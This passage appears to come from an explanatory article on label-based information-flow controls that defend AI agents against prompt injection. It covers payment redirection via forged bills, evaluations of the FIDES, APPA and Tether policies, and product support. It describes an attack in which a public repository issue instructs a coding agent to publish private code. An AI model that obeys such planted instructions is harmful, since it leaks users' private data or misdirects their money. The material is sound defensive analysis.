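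Labels can still limit the damage from a forged bill. If the file's label lists every possible writer, only those people could have redirected the payment. If the payment tool accepts only accounts from the firm's ledger, the forger can at most divert the money to another supplier. If Ana approves payments herself, the system can show her where the account number came from. In APPA, her approval covers one exact call and changes no labels. She may still approve a forged bill, but the forger can't reuse her approval for another payment.

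Policies can also be incomplete. Kravchenko and colleagues set up two configurations of FIDES's mechanisms and tested them on 20 simulated office workflows. Between 26% and 35% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and prompt. Their FIDES policies had no rules for details like exact recipients, the order of steps, or sending something only once. APPA's policy had such rules, and no attack succeeded against it. The same team wrote the policies for both systems, so the results are better evidence about incomplete policies than about which system is safer.

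One remedy is to state the forbidden outcome separately and prove that the policy prevents it. Tether's benchmark policy has 24 rules, and a mistake in one of them would be easy to overlook. Its designers wrote down seven properties, including that secret data never leaves the local machine, and proved in Lean that no sequence of allowed actions violates them. A language model can write such proofs safely, because Lean checks every step. The method catches a mistake in the rules only if it violates a property that someone thought to state. It also doesn't stop an agent from putting malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit, because the labels and actions look the same as for a legitimate edit.

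### Which products enforce labels

Microsoft documents label enforcement in software available in 2026, but the user or developer has to turn it on. GitHub's MCP server includes labels only if it is configured to. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the agent's whole context and enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's server. It doesn't yet support other servers. Together, the server's labels and this setting could stop a known attack in which an attacker uses an issue in a public repository to instruct the agent to publish code from a private one.

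Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, goes further with a security module in its Python package that hides untrusted results in variables, provides a quarantined model, and either blocks forbidden calls or asks a person. MCP has no agreed standard for labels yet. Microsoft puts them in the protocol's general metadata fields, where other software can ignore them, and plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal.

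Other products check agents' actions without tracking labels. Claude Code's Auto Mode relies on a model's judgement. According to Sistla and colleagues, Amazon's Strands Box checks the history of events but keeps no lasting labels on files, so a policy can follow copied data only through a fixed number of steps.
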